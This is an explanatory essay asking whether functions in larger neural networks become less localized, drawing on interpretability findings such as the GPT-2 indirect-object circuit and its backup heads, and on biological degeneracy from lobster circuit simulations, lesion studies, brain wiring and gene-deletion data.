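# Whether circuits become less localized in larger neural networks, and what degeneracy in biology predicts

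## Circuits, ablation and the argument that scale spreads functions out

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that explains a neural network's behaviour by finding the internal parts that produce it and working out how they interact. Its basic experiment resembles a lesion study in neuroscience, in which researchers remove a part, see what fails, and infer what the part did. This method has given its clearest results on small networks. Many researchers expect it to work less well on large ones because they think a large network spreads each function over more parts, or has other ways of carrying it out when one fails. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) warn that the gap between what models can do and what researchers understand about how they do it may widen as models grow. A narrower, empirical question is whether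 functions become less localized as networks grow, so that a behaviour depends less on a few identifiable parts.

### Inside a transformer

Nearly all the evidence comes from transformers, the design behind current language models. A transformer takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit, for how likely it is to come next. To compute these scores, it keeps a vector (a long list of numbers) for each position in the text, called the residual stream. Each layer takes the stream as input and adds its own output to it, so if layer *i* receives *x* and computes *y*, the next layer receives *x* + *y*. The output of an early part of the network can therefore reach the logits directly or by a great many routes through later parts.

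Attention heads and MLP layers write to the residual stream. An attention head moves information from one position to another. It computes a query at the current position, compares it with keys at earlier positions, and copies over a transformed version (the value) of the information at positions where the query and key match. An MLP layer processes each position separately through a row of hidden units, called MLP neurons. GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019 and interpretability researchers have studied ever since, has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each, for a total of 144.

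A circuit is a set of a network's parts, with the connections between them, that carries out a given behaviour. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien et al., 2022) treats the whole model as a graph *M*, whose nodes are components such as attention heads and neurons, and defines a circuit *C* as a subgraph of *M* responsible for some behaviour. Other researchers instead use features as nodes, meaning directions in the network's activity that correspond to something recognizable in the input.

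### Removing and swapping parts

Ablating a part means replacing its output with something uninformative, commonly in one of three ways. Zero ablation sets the output to 0, which is an arbitrary value. Later parts may rely on the ablated part's average output as a constant, so zeroing it can cause damage unrelated to the behaviour under study. Wang and colleagues found its results noisy. Mean ablation uses the part's average output over a reference set of inputs. This erases whatever varies across the set and keeps whatever is constant, so the choice of set determines what the experiment removes. Resample ablation uses the part's output on one other input. The rest of the network then receives a value that really occurs, but that value carries information from the other input, so the result can depend on which input the researcher picked.

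In activation patching, which generalizes this last operation, researchers run the network on two inputs and copy one part's activity from the first run into the second. Copying from a run where the behaviour is absent into one where it is present shows whether the part is needed. Copying in the opposite direction shows whether the part's signal is enough to restore the behaviour.

These two results correspond to necessity and sufficiency. Let *F*(*M*) be the score of the whole model *M* on a task. A set of parts *K* is necessary if *F*(*M* without *K*) is far below *F*(*M*). A circuit *C* is sufficient if *F*(*C*), the score when everything outside *C* is ablated, is close to *F*(*M*). Wang and colleagues measure sufficiency by the gap |*F*(*M*) − *F*(*C*)|, which they call faithfulness. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) uses a more demanding standard, "mechanistic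 faithfulness", which requires that the network really use the mechanism in the explanation. The paper tests this by disturbing parts of the network and comparing the downstream effects with those the explanation predicts. It also treats necessity as too restrictive a standard, since a mechanism can matter without being necessary when several work in parallel.

In a toy case from Wang and colleagues, a model contains two identical circuits and succeeds if either of them does, so each circuit is sufficient but not necessary. A researcher who finds only one has a perfectly faithful explanation that leaves out the other.

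### The circuit for indirect objects

The best-known circuit in a language model has this problem. It performs indirect object identification (IOI). If a sentence opens with "When Mary and John went to the store" and breaks off after "John gave a drink to", the next word should be "Mary". The usual score is the logit difference, here the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". Across 100,000 sentences built from 15 templates, GPT-2 small had an average logit difference of 3.56, or odds of about 35 to 1, and it gave the right name the higher logit 99.3% of the time. Researchers still use the task as a test bed, for instance in *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026).

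A simple procedure solves the task: find all the names so far, discard the one that occurs twice, and output the one that is left. Wang and colleagues found heads that match these steps by working backwards from the logits. They used path patching, a form of activation patching that changes a head's output only along chosen connections, and so separates its direct effect on the logits from its effect through other heads. For their ablations, they averaged activations over sentences with three unrelated names. Averaging over the original sentences would have preserved the information that one name occurs twice, which the task depends on.

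Three heads in the later layers, called name movers, directly raise the score of the right name. They attend from the end of the sentence to "Mary" and copy that name. When the researchers simulated perfect attention to a name, it was among the top five predictions more than 95% of the time for name movers, compared with less than 20% for an average head. Two other heads lower the score of the name they attend to. Wang and colleagues speculate that this hedges against confident mistakes.

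Four heads in somewhat earlier layers, called S-inhibition heads (S for subject), make the name movers attend to "Mary" rather than "John". They attend to the second "John" and add a signal to the name movers' queries that turns attention away from that name. Most of the signal encodes the position of the first "John", and a smaller part encodes the name itself. The S-inhibition heads depend on heads that detect the repeated name. Some of these attend directly from the second "John" to the first. Others, known as induction heads, detect the repetition in two steps, using heads that record at each position which token came before.

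Several heads do each of these jobs, so Wang and colleagues removed all the name movers at once to check for copies they had missed. The logit difference fell by only 5%. When they repeated the path patching on the damaged model, they found other heads now writing the answer to the logits, and they called the eight strongest "backup name movers". In the intact model, four of the eight behave much like name movers, two attend to both names equally and copy both, one favours the first "John", and one seems to copy the subjects of clauses. Biologists use "degeneracy" for different parts that can come to do the same job, as distinct from redundancy among identical parts. Wang and colleagues doubt that training would favour perfect duplicates, and point out that parts are more likely to look redundant when only a narrow slice of the model's text is examined. They guessed that the compensation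 came from dropout, which switches off random units during training, but left its origin open.

The final circuit has 26 heads in seven groups and reaches 87% of the full model's logit difference. It also helps predict some of the model's errors. If the model works by detecting the repeated name, then repeating "Mary" as well should cause errors. With an extra sentence mentioning Mary, the model ranked "John" above "Mary" 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. A third mention of "John" did not cause a similar increase.

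The faithfulness score, however, is weak evidence that the list of heads is complete, because a smaller circuit with no backup heads was just as faithful. Wang and colleagues therefore added a completeness test, which checks whether the circuit and the full model stay close when the same set *K* is removed from both. The two stayed close when *K* was a random set or a whole group of heads. But when an optimization procedure chose *K* to be as damaging as possible, they differed by up to 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference. These sets mixed heads from several groups and had no obvious interpretation. So even in a model with 144 heads, the most thorough circuit analysis of its day left out something that nobody could precisely identify.

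### Four meanings of "less localized"

People who say that functions are less localized in large models may mean any of four things, and evidence for one is often not evidence for another.

The simplest version of the claim is that more parts carry each behaviour in larger networks, but even this depends on how one counts. The IOI circuit uses 26 of GPT-2 small's 144 heads, or 18%, but only 1.1% of the combinations of head and token position, the figure Wang and colleagues give. If a model with 1,000 heads used 100 of them for the same task, the circuit would have about four times as many heads but make up a smaller share of the network, 10%. It would be hard to say whether the function had become more or less localized.

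A different claim is that larger networks have more alternatives, meaning several sets of parts that could each produce the behaviour. The name mover heads and their backups are the standard example. The number of alternatives is independent of how spread out the behaviour is. A long chain of parts that are all necessary has no alternatives, even though it is spread out. If either of two heads can do the whole job, there are alternatives with hardly any spread.

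One part of a network can also serve many behaviours. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) studied one cause of this sharing in tiny networks with artificial data. A space of *n* dimensions has room for only *n* directions at right angles, but for vastly more that are nearly at right angles. A network can therefore store more features than it has dimensions, though the features interfere somewhat with each other. The interference is low if few features are active at once. A network with two dimensions for five features kept only the two most important when the features were frequently active. When each feature was absent 90% of the time, it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon. This arrangement, called superposition, leaves single neurons responding to unrelated things. Sharing does not hide a part from ablation. If anything, ablation shows too much, because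 removing a shared part disrupts much besides the behaviour being studied.

Finally, some mean only that the parts are harder for a person to describe. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) argue that networks do not divide naturally into neurons and heads, because both respond to several unrelated things. If they are right, an untidy description may reflect a poor choice of units more than anything about the function. Better units have not removed the difficulty, though. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced computations in Anthropic's production model Claude 3.5 Haiku, using millions of learned features in place of neurons. They report satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

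### The argument from scale

The case against ablation in large models can be set out as follows.

1. In larger models a behaviour has more parts, or more alternative sets of parts.
2. Where alternatives exist, removing one part changes little.
3. Ablation methods read a part's role from the size of that change.
4. Therefore ablation methods miss more in larger models.

The "or" in premise 1 covers two different situations, and premise 2 applies to only one of them. If four heads each add 1 to a logit difference of 4, removing any one lowers it by 1, and the four losses add up to the whole. If the four heads form a chain, removing any one lowers it by 4. Testing heads one at a time would detect all of them in both cases, although with hundreds of small contributions, each could fall below the researcher's threshold. But if either of two heads can supply the full 4, removing just one has no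 effect, and a search that tests heads one at a time would miss both. So the conclusion needs the claim about alternatives, because more spread alone would make ablation more laborious but would not stop it from detecting the parts.

Premise 2 has good support from GPT-2 small. Removing the name movers caused a 5% loss, and Wang and colleagues also report that the model still did the task well when they knocked out any one MLP layer after the first, but could not do it at all when they knocked out all of those layers together. Someone who ran only the single ablations might have concluded that the later MLP layers were irrelevant.

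Premise 3 is true of the most common procedure, which ablates one part at a time, but not of ablation in general. Ablating a whole group at once revealed the backup heads. But the number of possible groups doubles with each additional head. Twenty-six heads already have about 67 million subsets, which is why Wang and colleagues sampled them instead of testing them all. Larger networks would therefore be harder to study by ablation even if their circuits kept the same structure, because there would be more combinations to try.

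That leaves premise 1, the only one about size. Venkatesh (2026), in *Architecture, Not Scale*, calls it the field's "standard assumption": larger models should have more redundant representations, distribute computation over more components and resist the ablations that work on small ones. Venkatesh thinks this belief is one reason researchers concentrate on small models and build automated tools to cope with larger ones. Venkatesh cites the papers by Elhage and colleagues and by Lindsey and colleagues for the assumption, but neither supports it well.

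Elhage and colleagues study how features share neurons. They don't address whether other components could perform the same function or what happens after an ablation, and they did not compare language models of different sizes. They leave the effect of scale as an open question. Superposition might disappear in a large enough model, affect a constant fraction of the features, or increase. The first possibility fits one of their working definitions, which describes a feature as a property to which a sufficiently large network will reliably dedicate a neuron. If that is right, functions would become more localized as networks grow, at least in the sense that features would share neurons less.

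Lindsey and colleagues found several pathways at work on almost every prompt they examined, and call parallel mechanisms "the rule, not the exception". When asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, the model reaches "basketball" both through features tied to Jordan and through a general pathway that promotes the names of sports. This is evidence of parallel routes in one model, but it doesn't show that larger models have more of them. Lindsey and colleagues, too, list how mechanisms "evolve with scale" as an open question. They did find that more features respond to the same meaning across English, French and Chinese in Haiku than in a smaller model. If one shared feature replaces three separate ones, the larger model may well use fewer parts for a given job. They also expect mechanisms to become harder to predict in advance as models grow more capable, but that is a claim about how easily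 mechanisms can be described, not how localized they are.

In the companion paper, Ameisen and colleagues count an average of 88 active features per token in an 18-layer research model and 235 in Haiku. This could mean that computation is more spread out in Haiku, but the difference could as easily come from the sets of features used to measure it. The research model's set had 10 million features and Haiku's had 30 million, and the research model's features reproduced its activity with about half the error (11.5% against 21.7%).

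Wang and colleagues took a preliminary look at GPT-2 medium, the next size up from the model they had analysed. Again, only a sparse set of heads wrote directly to the answer, which does not suggest greater spread. However, some of those heads did not attend to either name, and their function was unclear. Venkatesh notes that the assumption that scale spreads functions out has rarely been tested under controlled conditions, and rejects it after comparing six models from two families. In those models, the design of the attention layers was a better predictor of circuit concentration than size.

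## Degeneracy and redundancy in living systems

Biologists often find that an organism can function without one of its parts because a different part can do the same job. Gerald Edelman and Joseph Gally's *Degeneracy and complexity in biological systems* (2001) gave the usual definition of degeneracy, which is the ability of structurally different elements to perform the same function or yield the same output. If the elements are identical, the condition is called redundancy. The term "degeneracy" does not imply decay here, and Bernard (2023), in *Brain's Best Kept Secret*, traces it to atomic physics. Two electron orbitals of the hydrogen atom are degenerate if they have the same energy but place the electron differently in space. Their energies differ in a magnetic or electric field.

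Degenerate parts in biology also function differently from one another when conditions change, which identical parts can't do. The definition in *Degeneracy* (Whitacre, 2009) requires that the parts can replace one another under some conditions and do distinct things under others.

Robustness means that a trait persists when conditions vary or parts fail. Redundancy and degeneracy can both produce it, but a system can also be robust without alternative parts. For example, a thermostat uses feedback to keep a room at a steady temperature with a single heater. So if an organism still works after an injury, that is only weak evidence of degeneracy.

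Degeneracy can provide a kind of robustness that duplicates cannot. Whitacre illustrates this with a model of agents that can each do two tasks. In a café, for example, one worker might be able to bake or serve, and another to serve or clean. If the café has too many cleaners and too few bakers, the second worker can switch from cleaning to serving, which frees the first to bake. If each worker could do only one job, the spare cleaners could not make up for the missing bakers.

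The workers are also multifunctional, meaning that one element has several functions. *Multistability and metastability* describes multifunctionality as the complement of degeneracy, in which several elements share one function. The two often occur together, since parts with several functions may overlap in just one of them. But they are separate properties, and the neuron sharing that Elhage and colleagues studied is multifunctionality. *Degeneracy measures in biologically plausible random Boolean networks* lists "distributed redundancy", "functional redundancy" and "distributed robustness" as other names for degeneracy, so a paper that reports redundancy may well be about parts that differ.

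### Hard cases

The genetic code is the classic example of degeneracy, though it can look like redundancy. DNA specifies proteins in three-letter units called codons, and 61 of the 64 codons stand for just 20 amino acids. In the RNA copy that the cell reads, CUU and CUG both stand for leucine, so swapping one for the other leaves the protein's sequence unchanged. But the same mutation can affect the two codons differently. If the first letter changes to U, CUG becomes UUG, which still stands for leucine, but CUU becomes UUU, which stands for phenylalanine.

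Two identical copies of a gene are redundant if the cell controls them in the same way. If one copy is elsewhere in the genome and is active in other tissues, the two are no longer interchangeable. Mutations also accumulate separately in each copy, so a redundant pair can become a degenerate one.

Different proteins with overlapping roles fit the definition of degeneracy most easily. Whitacre gives the example of the adhesins, a family of yeast proteins that normally have separate roles in development but can perform each other's functions when the cell makes more or less of them than usual. Whole pathways can also be degenerate. Cells can process glucose by two chemical routes that can substitute for each other if necessary, although their overall effects on metabolism differ.

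Whether a system is classed as degenerate or redundant depends on what counts as a structural difference. Paclet and Duprat (2026) point out in *Degeneracy along the sensorimotor hierarchy* that no two groups of nerve cells are exactly alike, so on a strict reading almost everything in an organism would be degenerate. They discuss a review's example of a neuron with four inputs. If each input can make the neuron fire on its own, the review calls the inputs redundant. If the inputs are weaker and unequal, so that only certain combinations make the neuron fire, the review calls those combinations degenerate. The two cases differ only in connection strength, so the classification depends on whether a connection counts as part of the element. Tononi, Sporns and Edelman avoided the problem with a formula that compares only the elements' effects on a chosen output. The same question applies to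 attention heads, because all the heads in a model usually share one design and differ only in their learned weights.

### Twenty million lobster circuits

A simulation of a lobster's stomach rhythm is the best-known demonstration that different circuits can produce the same behaviour. This rhythm, called the pyloric rhythm, comes from a small cluster of nerve cells that fire in a fixed order, starting with a group of pacemaker cells, then a neuron called LP, then several neurons called PY. All the synapses (connections) between these groups are inhibitory, and LP and PY fire as they rebound from the pacemaker cells' inhibition.

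Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004) reduced this circuit to three model neurons and seven synapses. They used five versions of the pacemaker, five of LP and six of PY. These versions differed in the densities of the channels that carry current across the cell membrane. Each synapse had five possible strengths, from 0 to 100 nanosiemens (a unit of electrical conductance), except the three onto PY, which had a sixth option. Six components therefore had five options each and the other four had six, and the researchers simulated all 5⁶ × 6⁴ = 20,250,000 possible circuits.

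In 4,047,375 circuits, or 20%, the neurons fired in the right order with a pause after the pacemaker's burst. For a stricter test, Prinz and colleagues measured 15 features of the rhythm in recordings from 99 lobsters, such as the length of the cycle and of each burst. They kept only the circuits in which every feature fell within two standard deviations of the lobsters' average. That left 452,516 circuits, 2.2% of the total.

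These circuits had little else in common. They included all 150 combinations of model neurons, and six of the seven synapses ranged over every strength tested, including zero. Prinz and colleagues also picked a fast, a medium and a slow reference circuit and looked for others within 10% of each on all 15 features. They found 207 to 633 matches for each, and most of the synapses still varied over the full range.

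The exception was the synapse from LP to PY, which was stronger than 3 nanosiemens in only 0.1% of the successful circuits and is also weak in the living animal. So a system can have many solutions and still have a part that can vary only a little. Not every combination of the other parts worked either, since almost 98% of the circuits failed the strict test. Circuits with identical synapses could produce quite different rhythms if their neurons differed.

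The percentages mean little for real lobsters, because the researchers chose model neurons that already behaved suitably in isolation. In *Models Wagging the Dog*, Nowotny and Rabinovich asked more broadly whether a database of models is an adequate way to find out how real circuits are built. Prinz and colleagues themselves noted that fewer circuits might pass if they also had to work in the presence of the chemicals that modulate the rhythm in the animal.

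### Why a count of solutions is not enough

Paclet and Duprat develop this last point. The simulation established how many solutions there are and how far apart they lie, but it ran each circuit under only one condition, so it left open whether the solutions are equivalent. A disturbance that stops one solution will stop them all if they are equivalent, but only some of them if they differ in ways that matter. In Paclet and Duprat's view, only the second outcome shows degeneracy, and researchers can observe it only by testing the solutions under conditions other than those used to select them.

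The lobster study is an example of how testing circuits under a single condition can hide a synapse's function. Some of the successful circuits lacked a synapse altogether, but Prinz and colleagues cite earlier work in which seemingly superfluous synapses kept the rhythm regular when the individual neurons were chaotic. The simulation could not have revealed this function because all of its model neurons were regular.

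Paclet and Duprat's best example is an experiment by Powell and colleagues (2021) on crabs. A crab's stomach has a chewing rhythm, which researchers can start either by stimulating a particular neuron or by applying a peptide (a small protein-like molecule). The resulting rhythms are similar but involve different neurons and mechanisms. A hormone made the two rhythms diverge, even though it acted on the same current in the same neuron both times, but input from a sensory nerve affected both in much the same way. Someone who had tested only the sensory input would have seen no sign that the mechanisms differed.

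Whether a system is degenerate also depends on which output is considered. Paclet and Duprat discuss a simulated elbow that could still move smoothly without feedback from its tendon sensors, but no longer produced the three-burst pattern of muscle activity typical of fast movements. They conclude that degeneracy is a relation between a system, an output and a disturbance, much as solubility depends on the solvent.

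This standard is stricter than Edelman and Gally's definition, which requires only different structures and a shared function. Paclet and Duprat's paper is conceptual and presents no new measurements, but its standard seems right as a rule of evidence. Some later work on the lobster rhythm comes closer to meeting it. *Rhythmic circuit function is more robust to changes in synaptic than intrinsic conductances* generated 100 models with different parameters and similar output, then changed each model's parameters to test how robust its rhythm was. The rule also applies to the backup name movers in GPT-2 small. Judged only by what they do after the name movers are removed, they could be mistaken for spare copies. The better reason to call them degenerate is that several of them behave differently from name movers in the intact model.

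### Patients who keep an ability

Neurologists have long inferred what a brain area does from which abilities patients lose when it is damaged. Brain imaging added evidence of which areas are active while healthy people perform a task. These two kinds of evidence can conflict, because some patients can still perform a task after losing an area that is normally active during it.

Researchers at first hoped that combining the methods would identify the areas both necessary and sufficient for a task. Price, Mummery, Moore and colleagues (1999) tried this in *Delineating Necessary and Sufficient Neural Systems with Functional Imaging Studies*, using judgments about which things are similar in meaning. In healthy people, these judgments activated left temporal, parietal and inferior frontal areas more than judgments of physical size did. Damage to the temporal and parietal areas was known to impair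 the understanding of meaning, but the frontal activity did not by itself show that the task needed the frontal area.

Price and Friston (2002), in *Degeneracy and cognitive anatomy*, explain why each method has a blind spot. Suppose that either of two areas, A and B, is enough for a task. If both are active in healthy people, a scan looks just as it would if the task needed both. A patient who has lost only A performs normally, so A seems irrelevant. Damage to both areas is what distinguishes the possibilities:

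| Damage | If the task needs both A and B | If either A or B is enough |
|---|---|---|
| None | Ability kept | Ability kept |
| A only | Ability lost | Ability kept |
| B only | Ability lost | Ability kept |
| A and B | Ability lost | Ability lost |

Friston and Price (2011), in *Modules and brain mapping*, express this logic as probabilities. If lesions damage areas A and B independently, with probabilities *a* and *b*, the chance of a deficit is 1 − (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*) when the task needs both areas, and *ab* when either is enough. If each area has a 10% chance of damage, the chance of a deficit is 19% in the first case and 1% in the second. Deficits from degenerate systems will therefore be rare, and studies of patients with a single lesion will miss them. If enough areas can substitute for one another, a task might have no necessary area. *How to Characterize the Function of a Brain Region*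 describes a "conceptual mourning" among brain mappers once they accepted this.

Price and Friston's remedy is to alternate between brain scans and studies of patients with brain damage. Researchers can scan a patient who has lost area A but can still do the task, see which areas are active, and then look for patients who have lost those areas as well as A.

Friston and Price give an example from reading. Two patients each had damage to only part of a set of areas on the left side of the brain (the putamen and insula, which lie deep in the brain, and the parietal cortex), and both could still read. A third patient had damage to all of these areas and read poorly. Friston and Price infer that either of two pathways is enough for reading, one through the parietal cortex and the other through the putamen and insula. The pattern matches the right-hand column of the table, but it rests on three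 patients, and the third might have read poorly because the damage was more extensive.

### Three senses of degeneracy

The reading case is ambiguous in another way too. Healthy people with more activity in the putamen while reading aloud tended to have less in the parietal cortex, so different people may rely on different pathways. The two patients who could still read may always have used the pathway that survived, in which case their brains had no spare one.

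Noppeney, Friston and Price (2004), in *Degenerate neuronal systems sustaining cognitive functions*, distinguish these possibilities. A single brain may contain several systems that can each support a function. These may all be active together, or some may stay latent while the task is performed in the usual way. Alternatively, each person may have only one such system, which varies between people.

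In the lobster simulations, each model circuit stands for a different animal, and the results don't show that one animal could switch between solutions. Bernard writes the relation between a cause *x* and its effect *y* as *y* = *f*ᵢ(*x*), where *i* is the individual animal. A drug that blocks one type of channel might weaken the rhythm in some animals and do nothing in others, and the average effect might describe none of them well. Noppeney, Penny and colleagues (2006), in *Identification of degenerate neuronal systems based on intersubject variability*, treat such variation as evidence of degeneracy. If people use different systems for a task, their scans should fall into several clusters instead of scattering around one average.

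Interpretability researchers also use the word in a third sense, for a property of a network's parameters. Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability*, call networks degenerate because many choices of parameters implement the same function. In an attention head, for example, one matrix *A* extracts information from the residual stream and another, *B*, writes it back, and only the product *BA* affects the network's output. Doubling every number in *A* and halving every number in *B* changes nothing. More generally, for any invertible matrix *R*,

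(*BR*⁻¹)(*RA*) = *BA*.

In GPT-2 small, *R* is a 64-by-64 matrix, which gives 4,096 degrees of freedom among the 98,304 numbers in each head's *A* and *B*.

Bushnaq and colleagues measure this freedom through an "effective parameter count". In the simplest case it is the total number of parameters minus the number of independent ways to vary them without changing what the network computes. Trained networks also contain some noise, so the researchers allow an error ε, the average squared difference between the altered network's outputs and the original's. If *V*(ε) is the volume of parameter settings whose error is below ε, the effective count is

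*N*(ε) = 2ε · d log *V*(ε)/dε.

A parameter that affects the outputs in the ordinary way makes *V* grow in proportion to √ε and so adds 1 to the count, while a parameter with no effect adds 0.

This kind of freedom does not necessarily give a network backup components. Two versions of a head with different *A* and *B* but the same product give the same output for every input, so ablating the head does the same damage in both. They differ from the degenerate parts that biologists describe, whose outputs can diverge when the input changes.

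When researchers ablate parts of a single trained model, the directly relevant sense of degeneracy is the presence of alternatives within that model. Variation across individuals bears on whether a circuit found in one model will appear in another trained from a different random initialization. This variation could be large even if no single model had any backups.

The comparison with patients is also limited because a brain can relearn after an injury. Bernard suggests that a circuit of neurons may reconfigure itself to keep its rhythm when one type of channel fails. Researchers who ablate a head normally leave the remaining weights unchanged and test the model immediately, so anything that compensates must already be in the model, either active alongside the ablated head or inactive until that head's signal disappears.

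## What biology predicts for larger systems

The evidence from biology is mixed on whether degeneracy increases with system size. Support for an increase comes mostly from simulations of abstract systems, and the evidence against it comes mostly from brain anatomy.

Edelman and Gally argued that degeneracy goes together with complexity. Much of the quantitative support comes from simulated neural networks that Tononi, Sporns and Edelman studied. They call a system complex if its parts do different things but work together as a whole. Whitacre reports that complexity, measured this way, was low when neurons fired independently or all fired in step. Complexity rose sharply whenever the researchers increased degeneracy. Highly redundant networks were robust but never complex.

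The result concerns complexity, which a large system can lack. A billion neurons that fire independently, for example, have low complexity. The result applies to larger language models only if they are also more complex in this sense. They plausibly are, since they can do a wider range of things, but a wider range of behaviour doesn't show that their parts have become both more specialized and more interdependent.

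### Networked buffering

*Networked buffering* (Whitacre and Bender, 2009) describes a mechanism whose benefits do depend on size. It works like the café in which workers switched jobs to cover for a missing baker, but the chains of switches can be longer in a larger system. Suppose there are 100 jobs and each worker can do two of them. If the workers form closed groups, each with its own two jobs, a spare worker can help only with those two. If the pairs of jobs overlap so that they link all 100, a spare worker anywhere can help with any job through a chain of switches. With 1,000 jobs, a spare worker in a closed group can still help with only two, while one in the linked system can help with any of the 1,000.

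Whitacre and Bender tested the idea in a simulation of proteins. Each protein can contribute to at most two traits, and it has a fixed total contribution to divide between them. The environment requires a certain level *R*ⱼ of each trait *j*. If *T*ⱼ is the sum of all the proteins' contributions to that trait, the system's shortfall is

Σⱼ max(0, *R*ⱼ − *T*ⱼ).

The simulation goes through the proteins one at a time, tries small random changes to how each divides its contribution, and keeps the changes that are compatible with reducing the shortfall. Proteins in the redundant version come in groups that affect exactly the same traits, while those in the degenerate version overlap only partly in the traits they affect. The proteins' total capability is the same in both versions.

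The researchers then deleted genes and counted the combinations of deletions that each system could survive. The degenerate systems survived more of them, and their advantage grew with the size of the system. The advantage disappeared when only proteins that shared a function with the lost ones could adjust, so about half of the degenerate systems' robustness came from proteins that shared no function with the lost ones. Whitacre and Bender cite an analysis of gene deletions in yeast that gives a similar share.

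Most individual adjustments were small, which would make them hard to detect. If neural networks compensate this way, a researcher looking for a few strong backup heads could miss most of the compensation.

Whitacre and Bender's simulation shows that the same kind of overlap protects a large system more than a small one. It doesn't show that systems become more degenerate as they grow, because Whitacre and Bender set the pattern of overlap themselves. To predict more degeneracy in larger systems, a biologist would still need a reason why growth should produce the overlap.

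### Larger brains have sparser wiring

In *Neuronal interconnection as a function of brain size*, Ringo (1991) suggested the opposite, that larger brains may be more specialized because their connections must be sparser. *Evolution of the human brain* illustrates how quickly connections multiply with a network in which each of *U* units connects to every other. Such a network has *U*(*U* − 1) connections, so 10 units need 90 and 100 units need 9,900. Ringo argued that if a growing brain kept each neuron in contact with the same fraction of the others, wiring would take up a large part of any added volume, and the longer fibres would slow computation.

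Karbowski (2003), in *How does connectivity between cortical areas depend on brain size?*, estimated how quickly connections thin out. Let *N* be the number of neurons in the cortex, *M* the average number of synapses per neuron, and *V* the volume of grey matter, where the cell bodies lie. The chance that one neuron connects to another is then about *p* = *M*/*N*. Synapses are about equally dense in the grey matter of small and large brains, so *NM* is proportional to *V*, and *p* is proportional to *V*/*N*². In large, folded brains *N* grows roughly as *V*^0.9, which gives

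*p* ∝ *V*^(1 − 1.8) = *V*^(−0.8).

A human brain has about 615 times the volume of a rat's, so a connection between two given neurons is about 170 times less likely. *A Connectomic Hypothesis for the Hominization of the Brain* puts the chance in humans at roughly one in a million. Even so, wiring takes up a larger share of larger brains. According to *Scaling Principles of White Matter Connectivity*, white matter, which consists largely of long fibres, makes up 11% of brain volume in mice, 27% in macaques and 40–41% in chimpanzees and humans.

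Connections between whole areas of the cortex do not become sparser in the same way. Karbowski found that the chance of a connection between two areas depends only weakly on brain size, or not at all, with estimates of 25% for rats, 27% for cats and 15% for macaques. Whether a large brain looks more segregated than a small one therefore depends on whether one measures connections between neurons or between areas, much as how spread out a transformer circuit looks depends on which parts one treats as units.

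Brain scans give some support to Ringo's suggestion about specialization. Puxeddu, Faskowitz and colleagues (2024), in *Relation of connectome topology to brain volume across 103 mammalian species*, compared the wiring of 201 animals, whose brains ranged from less than 0.1 to about 1,600 cubic centimetres. They divided each brain into modules, which are groups of regions with many connections among themselves. Larger brains tended to have denser connections within modules (rank correlation 0.47). *The hypothesis of neuronal interconnectivity as a function of brain size*, by Hänggi, Jäncke and colleagues, found that larger human brains favour connections within hemispheres over those between them.

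Puxeddu and colleagues also report a result that fits less well. They calculated how easily signals could travel through each brain's wiring, either along the shortest path or along all paths at once. Smaller brains were better suited to sending signals along the shortest path, and larger brains to spreading them along many paths. If those paths can replace one another, larger brains may have more alternatives after all, although the calculation used only anatomy, not recorded activity.

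This evidence is all about wiring, and none of these studies examined what happens when a brain loses a part. A specialized area could still contain many neurons that can replace each other. The wiring argument suggests only that in a larger brain, fewer other areas can take over from a lost one.

### Essential genes

Researchers have deleted genes one at a time in many organisms, which is closer to an ablation experiment. A gene is essential if the organism can't live without it. If organisms with more genes have more degeneracy, a smaller share of their genes should be essential.

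The share of genes that are essential does not consistently fall as genomes get larger. It is lower in *E. coli* than in *Mycoplasma genitalium*, a bacterium with fewer genes. Glass and colleagues (2006), in *Essential genes of a minimal bacterium*, estimated that *M. genitalium* needs 382 of its 482 protein-coding genes, or 79%. Baba and colleagues (2006) tried to delete 4,288 *E. coli* genes one at a time and failed with 303, or 7%. But baker's yeast has nearly 6,000 genes, and *Functional profiling of the Saccharomyces cerevisiae genome* (Giaever and colleagues, 2002) found that about 19% were essential. Mice have over 20,000 genes, and when Dickinson and colleagues (2016) tested 1,751 of them in *High-throughput discovery of novel developmental phenotypes*, 410 deletions, or 23%, were lethal.

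So the essential share does not follow the number of genes. It may also be a poor measure of degeneracy, because a gene can be dispensable either because another gene compensates for its loss or because the test conditions did not require its function. The *E. coli* and yeast cells only had to grow in a laboratory dish with plenty of nutrients, whereas the mice had to develop from embryos. *M. genitalium* is a parasite whose ancestors lost many genes that their hosts made unnecessary, which would raise its essential share regardless of any effect of size. The comparison does not support a general rule in either direction.

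### Training many networks on one task

Researchers can change the size of an artificial network while holding its task fixed. Huang, Singh and colleagues (2024) did this in *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks*, using recurrent networks, which process a sequence step by step and carry an internal state from one step to the next. They trained 3,400 networks, 50 in each of 68 conditions, with different random starting weights. The four tasks were to remember the latest non-zero input on each of several channels, compare two pulses separated by a delay, generate a wave of a given frequency, and track a position from speed and direction. They stopped training each network soon after it reached a set error, so that the networks in a comparison were about equally accurate.

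Huang and colleagues use "degeneracy" for the differences among these trained networks, and measured it in three ways. For dynamics, they fitted each network's activity with a matrix *A* that predicts the next step from the preceding ones. The distance between networks *x* and *y* is

min over *C* of ‖*A*ₓ − *C A*ᵧ *C*⁻¹‖,

where *C* can be any rotation or reflection. For weights, they compared the matrices of recurrent connections after renumbering the units of one network to match the other as closely as possible, since the numbering is arbitrary. For behaviour, they tested the networks on longer trials or longer delays than in training and took the standard deviation of their errors.

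On harder tasks, separate networks had more similar dynamics but more different weights. Adding channels had this effect on all four tasks, including the memory task, where the number rose from 3 to 32. On the task with two pulses, a longer delay or an additional output had the same effect. Behaviour on the longer sequences also became more consistent. The differences in dynamics were well above noise, since two samples of activity from the same network differed, on average, by about a tenth as much as two separate networks did.

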